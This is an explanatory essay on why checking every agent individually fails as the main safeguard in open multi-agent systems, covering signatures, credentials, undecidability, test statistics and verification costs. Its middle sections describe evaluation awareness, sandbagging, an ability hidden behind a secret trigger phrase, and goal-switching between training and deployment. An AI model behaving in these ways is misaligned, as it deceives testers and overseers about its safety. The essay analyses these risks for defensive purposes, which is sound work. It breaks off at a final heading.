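# Why individual verification of every agent does not scale in open multi-agent systems

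## Open agent systems and what it means to verify an agent

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task over several steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last. The agents discussed here run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model plans, and ordinary software turns its output into actions (opening a web page, sending a message, paying a bill) and feeds the results back to the model.

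An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and its principal is the one on whose behalf it acts. Often these are the same, but when a travel company's agent books a trip for a customer, the company is the operator and the customer is the principal. A multi-agent system is one in which several agents can affect each other. It is open when agents from different operators can join and leave and no party controls or knows them all.

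The natural precaution in an open system is to check each agent before dealing with it. Even if one such check works, checking every agent may not keep a large system safe.

### How agents find, message and pay one another

Three protocols cover much of the practical business:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to discover and use outside tools, data sources and services.
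- Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent read a machine-readable description of another agent's skills and send it tasks.
- x402, which came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets a web server answer a request with a price, so that the agent can repeat the request with a payment attached.

Agents first have to find each other. Some use registries, which work like phone books. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents sharing an online environment listed themselves on public registries and built a public code repository as a contact point for outside agents. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design without a central directory. An agent condenses its user's task into a short digest and broadcasts it across a peer-to-peer network. Other agents judge whether the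 task suits them and, if interested, ask to connect. The parties then verify identities, check each other's reputations and negotiate terms. So far, Zhang and colleagues have prototyped and simulated parts of this design but have not deployed a complete network.

Payment is further along. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. A cardholder authorises an agent to buy something, and the merchant and the cardholder's and merchant's banks can recognise that an agent made the transaction.

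### Three settings, and who governs each

How much an agent's counterparty needs to prove depends on the rules that already bind them both. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their permissions, and has authority across the whole system. It trusts each agent because it knows the agent's provenance, having deployed the agent itself.

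In *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. No participant can inspect everyone else's agents, but all participants have agreed to the same terms and have somewhere to take disputes.

In *open environments*, no central body governs. An agent may know nothing about a counterparty's principal, incentives or software, and the counterparty may be a human. Reid and colleagues describe trust here as "verified or absent", and their default is to distrust every counterparty and to contain and verify every interaction. Operators can also voluntarily build shared standards, with common registries and reputation systems, though Reid and colleagues judge this infrastructure largely immature.

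Most agents today operate in settings far from the third. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside companies, and that firms gave their public-facing agents narrow jobs and strict limits. Open systems do exist, but the question of how to secure them is partly about where current practice is heading.

### Four claims behind the word "verified"

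Verification means checking a stated claim about an agent against evidence. So "this agent is verified" is an incomplete sentence until someone supplies the claim. There are four common candidates:

1. **The key claim:** this agent holds this cryptographic key.
2. **The principal claim:** this person or organisation answers for the agent.
3. **The software claim:** this particular software is running.
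4. **The behaviour claim:** the agent will act acceptably.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A thief who copies an agent's key can satisfy the first. A respectable company can answer for an agent that runs badly flawed software. Software that matches its published version can still do something harmful when given an untested input.

Zhang and colleagues want open networks to bind together the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity that others can hold to account, which covers the first three claims. They add a reputation system because this binding does not establish how the agent will behave. The claim about behaviour, which is the one people usually care about, differs from the others because it concerns the future and all the evidence for it comes from the past.

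### A purchase between strangers: the signed request

Suppose an architecture practice in Lyon uses an agent to get a 40-page tender document translated by the evening. The agent searches a registry and finds another agent that offers to do the job for $60. The two agents' operators have never heard of each other.

When the buyer's agent contacts the seller's website, the seller must first tell it apart from every other automated visitor. Web Bot Auth is a method for doing that. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why the older methods fall short. Anyone can copy the text label a program uses to identify itself to a website. Lists of network addresses become confusing when agents run on rented cloud machines. Sharing a secret password would require a separate arrangement between the agent and every site on the internet.

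Their method uses digital signatures, which rely on a pair of keys. The private key, which its owner keeps secret, produces a mark on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that mark. The exchange goes like this:

1. The buyer's operator publishes the agent's public key in a directory at a secure web address.
2. The agent writes its request to the seller's site and adds three headers (lines of information that travel with a web request). One gives the address of the key directory. Another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, when the signature was made, when it expires and which key made it. The last holds the signature itself.
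3. The seller's site reads the directory address and fetches the public keys, unless it already has them from an earlier visit.
4. The site picks out the right key, checks the signature, and decides under its own policy what to do with the request.

The signature must cover at least the name of the site the agent is contacting and the directory address. In Meunier and Major's example, the signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or a little over three hours, and they recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The time limit matters because a minimal signature doesn't cover the rest of the request. Anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse its signature at the same site, for a different page or with different content, until the signature expires. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request.

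The seller now has a web address and a key published there, and it knows that someone holding that key signed the message. When the directory sits at a standard location on a domain, the domain's operator also vouches for the keys, but the seller may not know who that operator is. Meunier and Major note that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

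An agent can also abandon its address and set up a new one. The protocol includes nothing to prevent this, which leaves room for Sybil identities (many identities that one party presents as independent participants). Meunier and Major designed the method for honest clients that want sites to recognise them when they return, and it works well for that purpose. An operator can replace its keys without losing its standing, because the address stays the same.

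### The signed credential

On the buyer's side, the architects' agent needs to establish who is accountable for the seller before it hands over a confidential tender document. A signature from the seller's own key cannot establish that, so a third party has to confirm it.

A credential is a signed statement about an agent that others can check. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a common format for credentials, called *verifiable credentials*. It also has a standard for *decentralised identifiers*, which are names that a party can create and control with its own keys, without a central registrar. Looking up such an identifier returns a document listing its public keys. The identifier therefore supports the key claim, and a credential can attach further claims to the identifier.

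The process involves an issuer, a holder and a relying party. The translation company (the holder) creates an identifier for its agent and goes to an issuer, which might be a business registry, a bank or one of the new "Know Your Agent" services. The issuer looks at evidence, such as company records, and asks for proof that the company controls the agent's key. It then signs a credential stating, for example, that the company answers for the agent with this identifier from 1 October to 30 December. The holder presents the credential to any relying party that asks for it.

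The architects' agent is the relying party. It sends the seller a random number to sign, and the signature shows that the seller holds the key named in the credential and hasn't copied the credential from someone else. The agent also checks the issuer's signature, the credential's dates, and whether the issuer has revoked the credential (withdrawn it early). If these checks pass, the agent must still decide whether to believe the issuer, and cryptography can't help with that decision. A relying party that accepts an issuer without further verification is treating it as a trust anchor.

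The credential covers the principal claim as of the day the issuer checked it. If the translation company goes out of business in November, the credential will still pass every check until 30 December unless the issuer notices and revokes it. Shorter lifetimes narrow this gap but require credentials to be issued more often.

Even a principal that answers for an agent may not have authorised a particular deal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with permission to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. The principal is real and identified, but it did not authorise the purchase. Because the deal took place in a marketplace with shared rules, the buyer at least has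 a dispute process, which the architects in Lyon may not have.

### Software, behaviour and payment

The architects might also want to know whether the seller's agent runs a version of its software that deletes documents after use. They can check this with attestation, which is signed evidence, often from hardware, of which software a machine is running. This works if the buyer knows which version to look for and has some reason to think that version deletes documents.

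The payment check shows the seller that the $60 has arrived or that a card network will honour it. A card payment is also some evidence for the principal claim, since a bank has an account holder on file. The check provides no evidence about the quality of the translation or what happens to the tender document afterwards.

By early evening the two agents have exchanged a signed request, a credential, perhaps an attestation, and money. Every check has passed, but the behaviour claim is still unverified. The seller's past reviews give the buyer some evidence, although Reid and colleagues warn that an adversarial counterparty can easily manipulate a track record. They advise operators to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it has been so far.

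### Where agent identity standards stand in late 2026

None of the three standards bodies most involved has finished a standard for identifying an arbitrary agent on the open internet.

The most visible work has come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced an AI agent standards programme early in 2026. Its priorities include research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed starting with agents inside enterprises, where organisations have more control and visibility. The paper excluded external agents from untrusted sources from the initial effort but left open the possibility of covering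 public-facing agents in later rounds. This order is sensible, but it postpones work on open systems.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Two blog posts followed, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October. The second sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They cover both consumer and enterprise uses, and NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.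 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Galluzzo describes the demonstration project as planned.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, is more concrete. Its *WG Action*, the notice that announced the Web Bot Auth working group, describes automated clients that seek to prove they belong to a specific company, developer or product. The draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, became a working-group document in September 2026. It remains a work in progress and lapses on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A separate IETF draft, which Sheffer (2026) circulated in April, uses similar signatures to authenticate software workloads (programs running in data centres and clouds).

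The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Booth and colleagues list it among the existing standards that could carry over to agents, and MCP already relies on it and on OAuth, a related standard for granting access. Both standards are mature, but they work best when a service already has some relationship with whoever vouches for the visitor, and strangers in an open system often lack such a connection. Reid and colleagues also find that no institution is yet clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

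### The thesis

Verifying every participant individually before dealing with it stops working as the main safeguard as an open multi-agent system grows. Creating an identity can take far fewer resources than checking it properly, and one operator can pose as many agents. Someone must also verify each verifier. An agent that passed its check last month may have changed or been taken over since, and constant checks would expose everyone's activity.

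The thesis applies only to verifying every agent as the main safeguard, the one that has to hold when everything else fails. A bank can still closely examine the few agents that try to move large sums. The thesis is also consistent with the approach of Reid and colleagues, who pair verification with containment in open environments. It does imply that containment should not be dropped just because every agent has a credential.

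Verification is still useful. The seller in the example benefits from recognising an honest customer who returns, and a sound credential identifies a company that the buyer can complain to or sue.

The argument does not show that verification fails in closed systems. An organisation that governs all its own agents issues their keys, knows what software it installed and can switch an agent off. It also decides how many agents there are, so whoever adds an agent also has to check it. In an open system, one party adds agents and another has to check them, and the first has little reason to care how much work this creates for the second. Federated systems fall in between. A marketplace, for example, can refuse entry, so the argument applies to it only to the extent that membership is easy to get.

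## What a check can and cannot establish about an agent

The architects in Lyon still do not know whether the translation agent will translate the tender document faithfully and keep it confidential. They could hold the agent to a set of rules, read its code or test it. Each method establishes something about the agent, but none can show in advance that an unknown agent will behave as required.

### Rules about what an agent believes

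In the 1990s, researchers wrote agent communication languages so that agents from different companies could deal with each other. Each language was a set of message types, like "inform", "request" and "promise", with agreed meanings. France Télécom's Arcol, which became the basis for a proposed standard, defined these meanings by the sender's state of mind. An agent could inform another that it was raining only if it believed this and had established that the other agent did not. Oddly, this meant an agent couldn't close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, because it knew the other side already believed that was the price.

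The rules of agent communication languages were difficult to enforce. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) examined when an independent observer could determine whether an agent follows a language's rules. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) restated why rules about belief are hard to check. Checking a rule such as "the sender believes what it asserts" means showing that a program meets that specification, but nobody knew how to work out what a program believes. Most programs contain no list of beliefs, and two programs with identical lists can still act differently.

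Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even someone who knows exactly how an agent works cannot derive a unique set of beliefs and intentions from that knowledge, and outsiders seldom know that much. Language models have not removed this difficulty. An agent can now write that it intends to delete the tender document after use, but the architects can't check whether that statement is sincere.

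### Checking promises instead

Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a precise notion of knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole system that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. Two states look the same to an agent when its memory and its place in its program are the same in both. One can derive a logical formula describing every possible run of the system from the programs of all the agents, and try to prove from it that the agents obey the language. This works in principle, but the proof needs every agent's program, and a stranger on the open internet doesn't have those, unlike an organisation that runs all the agents.

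Singh proposed checking public commitments instead. He writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), which means that agent x owes it to agent y, within group G, that p is or becomes true. The public act creates the commitment, whatever the agent privately intends. In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid even if the person was only stretching.

If the translation agent promises the finished document by 6 p.m. for $60, anyone who can see the messages and the delivery can tell at that time whether it kept the promise, without looking at its software. This is much better than guessing at the agent's beliefs, and it suits companies that want to keep their code secret.

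However, the answer comes late. Singh accepts that an agent can break any commitment, and he adds further commitments that govern what happens when it does. These help only if the group G has some power over the agent, which it may not have in an open system. The method also covers only what others can observe. The architects will see whether the translation arrives, but not whether the agent kept a copy.

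### Why no program can clear every other program

Suppose the translation company hands over its agent's complete code. Could any program determine from the code, before any deal, whether the agent will ever leak a document?

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does when it runs rather than how its text looks. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has.

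The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Imagine that someone has a perfect leak checker. Take any program A, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run A, keeping everything it does hidden.
2. If A ever stops, publish the tender document.

For any program A, we can write a new program that leaks a document if A stops and not otherwise. A perfect leak checker could therefore be used to determine whether A stops. Turing showed that no program can do this for every A, so a perfect leak checker cannot exist.

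*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program, only a few lines long, that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Mathematicians have not proved the conjecture, but they have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program would pass any test that people have time to run. To certify the program as safe, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

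Pérez-Acle then asks what finite evidence, of a kind a machine can check, could ever establish about programs. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by using about the whole time limit |

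A checker can detect a forbidden action by watching the program until it happens. Confidentiality is harder to check because the checker has to compare what the program publishes when it holds one secret with what it publishes when it holds another. Outputs that match so far may differ later. If one run has published a line and the other has published nothing, the other may just be slow.

The time limit in the last row reflects the fact that real agents do stop. Pérez-Acle shows that even with this limit, a checker that is always right cannot also be fast. The counterexample is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. If the checker reaches a verdict before time runs out, the verdict is wrong. In the worst case, then, inspecting the code in advance is hardly quicker than running the program in a sealed environment and watching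 it.

### What Rice's theorem does not forbid

Verifying an individual agent may still be possible. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but people regularly prove things about particular programs.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always produces acceptable outputs. It also shows that developers can build an unlimited number of provably acceptable systems if they start with components proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve that property. For example, suppose an image classifier must report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If its last step limits the output to that range, the proof takes one line, however complicated the rest of the classifier is.

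The theorem also doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size, because such a network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. A tender document is long, but even ten characters of plain text take up 80 bits, which allows about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> inputs. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need 38 million years.

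Some methods are more efficient than testing every input, but they have limits too. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal showed that checking a feed-forward network (where information passes straight from input to output) for a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard. So no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks get larger.

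Melo and colleagues suggest filtering a network's outputs instead of verifying the network. A second program judges each output and replaces any bad one with something harmless, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but nobody has an exact definition of a faithful translation. Agents are also harder to check because they call the model in a loop that may never end, and approving each output separately doesn't establish where the whole sequence leads. Capping the number of steps at least guarantees that the agent stops.

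Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that worst-case programs rarely turn up by chance, because somebody has to construct them. That is reassuring for an ordinary buyer where programmers make honest mistakes, but less so in an open system, where a hostile operator can choose what to submit.

A checker can also protect itself by refusing whatever it cannot clear. It then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. A marketplace could require agents to use a restricted, provable design, but this would turn away many harmless agents, probably including most of those that run on large language models. In the Lyon case this is hypothetical, because the seller is unlikely to hand over its code.

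### How much a clean test record shows

That leaves testing. Suppose a tester gives the agent n independent tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the record is evidence that p is low. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

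(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails one test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and reaching 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 474,000 tests.

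Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 jobs may not be very safe. If 10,000 agents each handle 1,000 jobs a day and fail at that rate, the system has 100 failures a day. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure, since leaked tenders do harm that clumsy sentences do not.

Someone also has to mark the tests. Reid and colleagues observe that agents are strongest in software engineering partly because programs can check the results automatically, while a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. Translation is closer to legal work in this respect, so testing the Lyon agent 300,000 times on 40-page documents would produce 12 million pages for somebody to read.

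### The assumptions behind the rule of three

The calculation is sound, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in an open system.

The tests have to be independent. A tester might produce 300,000 tasks by changing the names and dates in 500 templates. If the agent either handles a template or doesn't, the tester has effectively run only 500 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.6%.

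Tests also have to resemble the agent's real work. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models, so even tests that look representative may miss failures. Hostile counterparties make this much worse because they don't send typical inputs. Suppose an agent fails only when a document contains one unusual sentence, which appears in one in ten million ordinary documents. The agent will almost certainly pass 300,000 tests, but an attacker who discovers the sentence can make the agent fail every time.

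A test record describes the version of the agent that the tester examined. It can become irrelevant if someone updates the agent's model, instructions or tools, or if an attacker takes control of the agent.

Finally, the agent has to behave the same way during tests as it does at work. This assumption is less safe for a language model than for most products, such as a bridge, because the model processes the text of the test and may respond to signs that it is a test.

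### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a 2026 experiment in which models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, after further training on texts that describe evaluation procedures. This suggests that knowing about evaluations can make a model score as safer than it is. The researchers supplied that knowledge deliberately, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary models. But ordinary models also learn from internet text, which includes many descriptions of safety tests.

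This can happen without a hidden plan if the model has learned that questions of a certain style call for careful answers. Melo and colleagues also discuss a more worrying case, which they present as theoretically possible, where a large enough model pursues the intended goal during training and switches to another one in use. In both cases, the test results come from conditions that don't apply later.

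A small extension of the rule of three shows how quickly the evidence weakens. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, while it fails real jobs and unrecognised tests at the rate f. The tests then fail at the rate (1 − r)f, and n clean tests give the bound

f ≤ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If an agent passes 300,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The bound rises to 1 in 10,000 if the agent recognises 90% of the tests, and to 1 in 1,000 if it recognises 99%. An agent that recognises every test could fail at any rate in actual use. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so the bound is uncertain even when the agent passes them all.

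Testers can make their tests look more like real work, most effectively by using real work. For example, a buyer might quietly have a human translator check one in fifty delivered jobs. The agent can't easily tell which jobs these are, so r should be close to zero. But the check was supposed to happen before the buyer dealt with the agent, and by this point the buyer has already given the agent its documents.

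### Why a test cannot show that an ability is absent

Besides how often an agent fails, a relying party sometimes wants to know whether the agent can do something at all, such as break into another company's computers.

If an agent breaks into a test system, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way or given it the wrong tools. Reid and colleagues describe how scaffolding (software around the model that provides memory, planning and tools) can improve the same model's performance, so failing with one set of tools is little evidence that the agent would fail with another. The agent may also have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

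A developer can deliberately hide an agent's ability from testers. Suppose the agent is trained to reveal the ability only when a request contains a secret phrase of 12 lower-case letters. There are about 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> such phrases, so a tester who tries 300,000 of them at random has about three chances in a trillion of finding the right one. On every wrong guess, the agent behaves exactly like one without the ability.

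More thorough testing makes a negative result stronger. A tester who tries many phrasings, provides good tools and has direct access to the model can reasonably conclude that an ability is unlikely to be there. But a stranger who can only send messages to the agent has few of these options, so a credential based on such tests can establish only that they did not find the ability.

### Whether the tested model is still the one answering

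Many operators rent a model from a provider and send it requests through an interface. The translation company may have tested the model it rents thoroughly, but the provider could later replace it with a cheaper one under the same name. Neither the company nor its customers would see the change directly.

An auditor can look for signs of a model swap in an agent's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently, and the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the advertised model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the swap, about 240 repetitions are enough to tell the two apart.

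If the provider swaps the model for only one request in ten, the frequency of "yes" falls from 70% to 69%, rather than to 60% as it would if every request were swapped. The auditor then needs about 23,000 repetitions to detect the swap, a hundred times as many as for a full swap, because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Using many different questions reduces the number of samples in both cases, but a one-in-ten swap still takes a hundred times as many.

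The auditor also needs to know how the real model answers. The auditor can find this out if the developer has published the model and the auditor can run a copy. If only the provider has the model, the auditor can at best compare today's answers with last month's. A difference shows that something changed, but the change might be a harmless adjustment to the settings.

A dishonest provider can also watch for the audit. Thousands of repetitions of one question are easy to spot, and the provider can send them to the advertised model while giving everyone else a cheaper one. This resembles evaluation awareness, except that the provider recognises the test rather than the model. Hardware attestation could give more direct evidence of which model is running, if the provider offers it and the auditor trusts the hardware.

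### Sound agents that fail together

A system can fail even if every agent in it has passed a perfect individual check, because some failures aren't in any one agent. Reid and colleagues describe these failures as emerging from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach.

In one example, two translation companies give their agents the same sensible rule. An agent that is too busy to take a job passes it to a partner and offers 10% more than the agent itself was due to receive. The company loses a little money but keeps its customer. In tests with a partner that has time to do the work, both agents deliver every translation.

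One busy afternoon, each agent has the other as its partner. The first is full, so it passes the architects' $60 job on for $66. The second is also full and passes the job back for $72.60. After 25 hand-offs the offer is about $650, and nobody has translated a page. Both agents have followed their rules at every step, and their keys, companies and software all match their credentials.

Choosing partners more carefully wouldn't solve this. If 1,000 agents each name one partner among the others and all are busy, a job passed from partner to partner must return to an agent it has already visited within 1,000 hand-offs, because no new agents remain. The loop may be long, and each company sees only the jobs that come in and go out.

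Testing agents in combination would catch some of these failures. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and the membership of an open system keeps changing. A simpler remedy is to attach a counter to every job and have agents refuse any job that has already been passed on five times. This stops a loop even if no one knows which agents are in it, as long as at least one of them enforces the limit and the others don't reset the count.

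## How the cost of checking grows with the number of agents

An imperfect check can still be worth making if it takes few resources. Whether an open system can check every agent depends on how many checks that requires and who provides the resources for them.

### Counting the checks

Suppose every relying party accepts the same verifier. With N agents in the system, that verifier makes N first checks, at a cost of c each. Some agents then leave and new ones replace them. If a share d of the population is new each day, the verifier makes another dN first checks a day. It may also re-check the agents it has already admitted, r times a day at a cost of e each. Its daily running cost is

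N(dc + re)

so twice as many agents cost twice as much to check.

Without a shared verifier, agents have to check each other. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many agents form about a hundred times as many pairs. If both agents in each pair check each other, there are twice as many checks as pairs.

That is an upper limit, because most agents never meet. If each agent deals with k others, only Nk/2 pairs need checking, and this number grows in proportion to N if k stays constant. But k may well rise, since software can compare more sellers than people do. An agent that asks 50 unfamiliar sellers for a quote must check all 50 for one purchase, unless it postpones the more demanding checks until it has chosen a seller.

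Short-lived agents increase the turnover term. An agent may start several helpers for parts of a task and close them minutes later. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a design for authenticating agents, cites a figure of more than 60 billion agent runs on the platform CrewAI. If every run had counted as a new agent needing a one-cent check, the checks would have cost more than $600 million.

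Checking helpers takes less work if the parent agent signs a statement for each one, so that the parent's principal is responsible for them all. A relying party then only has to check the extra signature. This works for the principal claim but not for the software and behaviour claims, because a helper may run a different model or follow different instructions from its parent.

### An example with assumed numbers

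If a person spends two minutes reviewing each agent in a marketplace of 100,000, the first round of reviews takes about 3,333 hours, or nearly two years of work for one person. If 10% of the agents are new each day, the marketplace needs 10,000 reviews daily. Those take about 333 hours, which requires about 42 full-time reviewers.

If a computer does the checking at one cent per check, checking 100,000 agents once costs $1,000. Checking them every hour costs $24,000 a day, or about $8.8 million a year.

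If the marketplace makes no checks and every pair of agents needs a separate check, about five billion checks are required, which cost $50 million at one cent each. If each agent has only 20 partners, there are a million pairs and the checks cost $10,000, still ten times the cost of a single round by the shared verifier.

### Why linear growth is affordable

The hourly checks cost 24 cents per agent per day. If the marketplace earns a dollar a day from each agent, it can afford them whether it has 100,000 agents or 10 million. Card networks screen enormous numbers of payments on this basis, because each payment brings in a fee.

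Human review is harder to expand, since 10 million agents would need about 4,200 reviewers and hiring takes time. The failures that Reid and colleagues examine include oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Still, large companies do employ thousands of reviewers. If every new agent were an honest, paying customer, the cost of checking would be an ordinary business expense.

### False applicants

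In an open system, many applicants may be dishonest and not pay for their checks. A program can create a new cryptographic key in a fraction of a second and fill in an application for it. If each application costs a to send and c to check, an attacker with a budget B can send B/a applications, and the verifier has to spend Bc/a to check them all. Each dollar the attacker spends therefore costs the verifier c/a dollars.

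Suppose an application costs a hundredth of a cent to produce and reviewers earn $30 an hour, so that a two-minute review costs $1. Reviewing an application then costs 10,000 times as much as producing it. For $100, an attacker can send a million applications, which would take the marketplace about 33,333 hours and $1 million to review. These applicants bring in no business, so the marketplace's revenue doesn't rise to cover the cost.

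The 42 reviewers can handle about 10,000 applications a day, so the million false applications would occupy them for about 100 days. Honest applicants wait in the same queue. If 10,000 of them apply on the day of the attack and the reviewers pick at random, only about 100 of them get a review that day. The marketplace could cut each review to a few seconds, but then more false applicants would get in.

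An automated filter can reduce the marketplace's costs. If a check costing one cent per application removes 99% of the false ones, the marketplace spends $10,000 on the filter and another $10,000 reviewing the remaining 10,000 by hand. It still spends 200 times as much as the attacker, down from 10,000 times. An attacker who uses a language model to write more convincing applications will get more of them past the filter.

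Application fees could close the gap, though honest newcomers would have to pay them too. The verifier can also make applicants do the computing. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a working system in which an agent produces a cryptographic proof that its registered operator has passed a biometric check and that the agent is running its registered code. On an ordinary Apple M1 computer, each stage of the proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce but only 14 to 93 milliseconds to check. A million worthless proofs would take the verifier at most about 26 hours of computing to check, compared with 33,333 hours of human review.

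This protects the verifier from overload, but it doesn't keep a determined attacker out. At the measured speeds, one computer could produce the operator and code proofs for more than 1,800 agents a day. The design limits the attacker by requiring each user to first pass a real-person check with an approved institution. The institution has to pay for these checks, so some of the cost moves to it from the marketplace.

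### What authenticating an agent costs

The fastest check is verifying a signature, which takes a modern processor well under a millisecond. Measurements by Xu and colleagues show that most of the delay in authenticating an agent comes from steps other than verifying the signature.

In their system, one agent checks another's credentials much as the architects' agent did, but looks up the public keys on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. This took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain and the network. The verifier then tested whether the agent was working by setting it a small task (summarise a text, compute its digital fingerprint, report the time) and judging the answer with its own language model. This test also took about 6.5 seconds. The whole procedure, including a final check that both agents had the same record of their conversation,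 took about 13.5 seconds.

Since most of that time is waiting, a computer can run many checks at once. The rate rose from 0.07 completed procedures a second with one pair of agents to 3.25 with 50 pairs, the most that Xu and colleagues tested. To check 100,000 agents every hour, a verifier would need to complete about 28 a second, roughly nine times the highest measured rate. That looks achievable with more machines, if the blockchain and the model provider can handle the traffic. But the experiment matched each agent with its own verifier, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of agents contact one verifier at once.

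Registration took about 15 seconds and cost the agent's side an estimated $0.88. In this case, creating an identity costs at least as much as checking it.

The timings leave out the most demanding part of the design. Before signing a credential, an issuer is supposed to test the agent's tools, run standard benchmarks and confirm any claims about legal compliance. In the prototype, the issuer only fills in a template and signs it.

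### People, firms and behaviour

Checking a person or a firm takes longer because someone has to judge documents, at least in difficult cases. If an analyst paid $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on a company's records, the check costs $10. But a company with 1,000 agents needs only one such check, after which it can sign for each agent itself. The check then costs one cent per agent, and the total cost of such checks depends on the number of principals rather than the number of agents.

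The results of behavioural tests are harder to share between agents. Bounding an agent's failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed one cent each. Agents that run identical software can share the result, but those with different instructions or tools may need separate tests, which would cost $300 million for 100,000 different agents. If a person had to spend two minutes marking each test, marking the tests for one agent would take 10,000 hours.

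### Proving which model produced an answer

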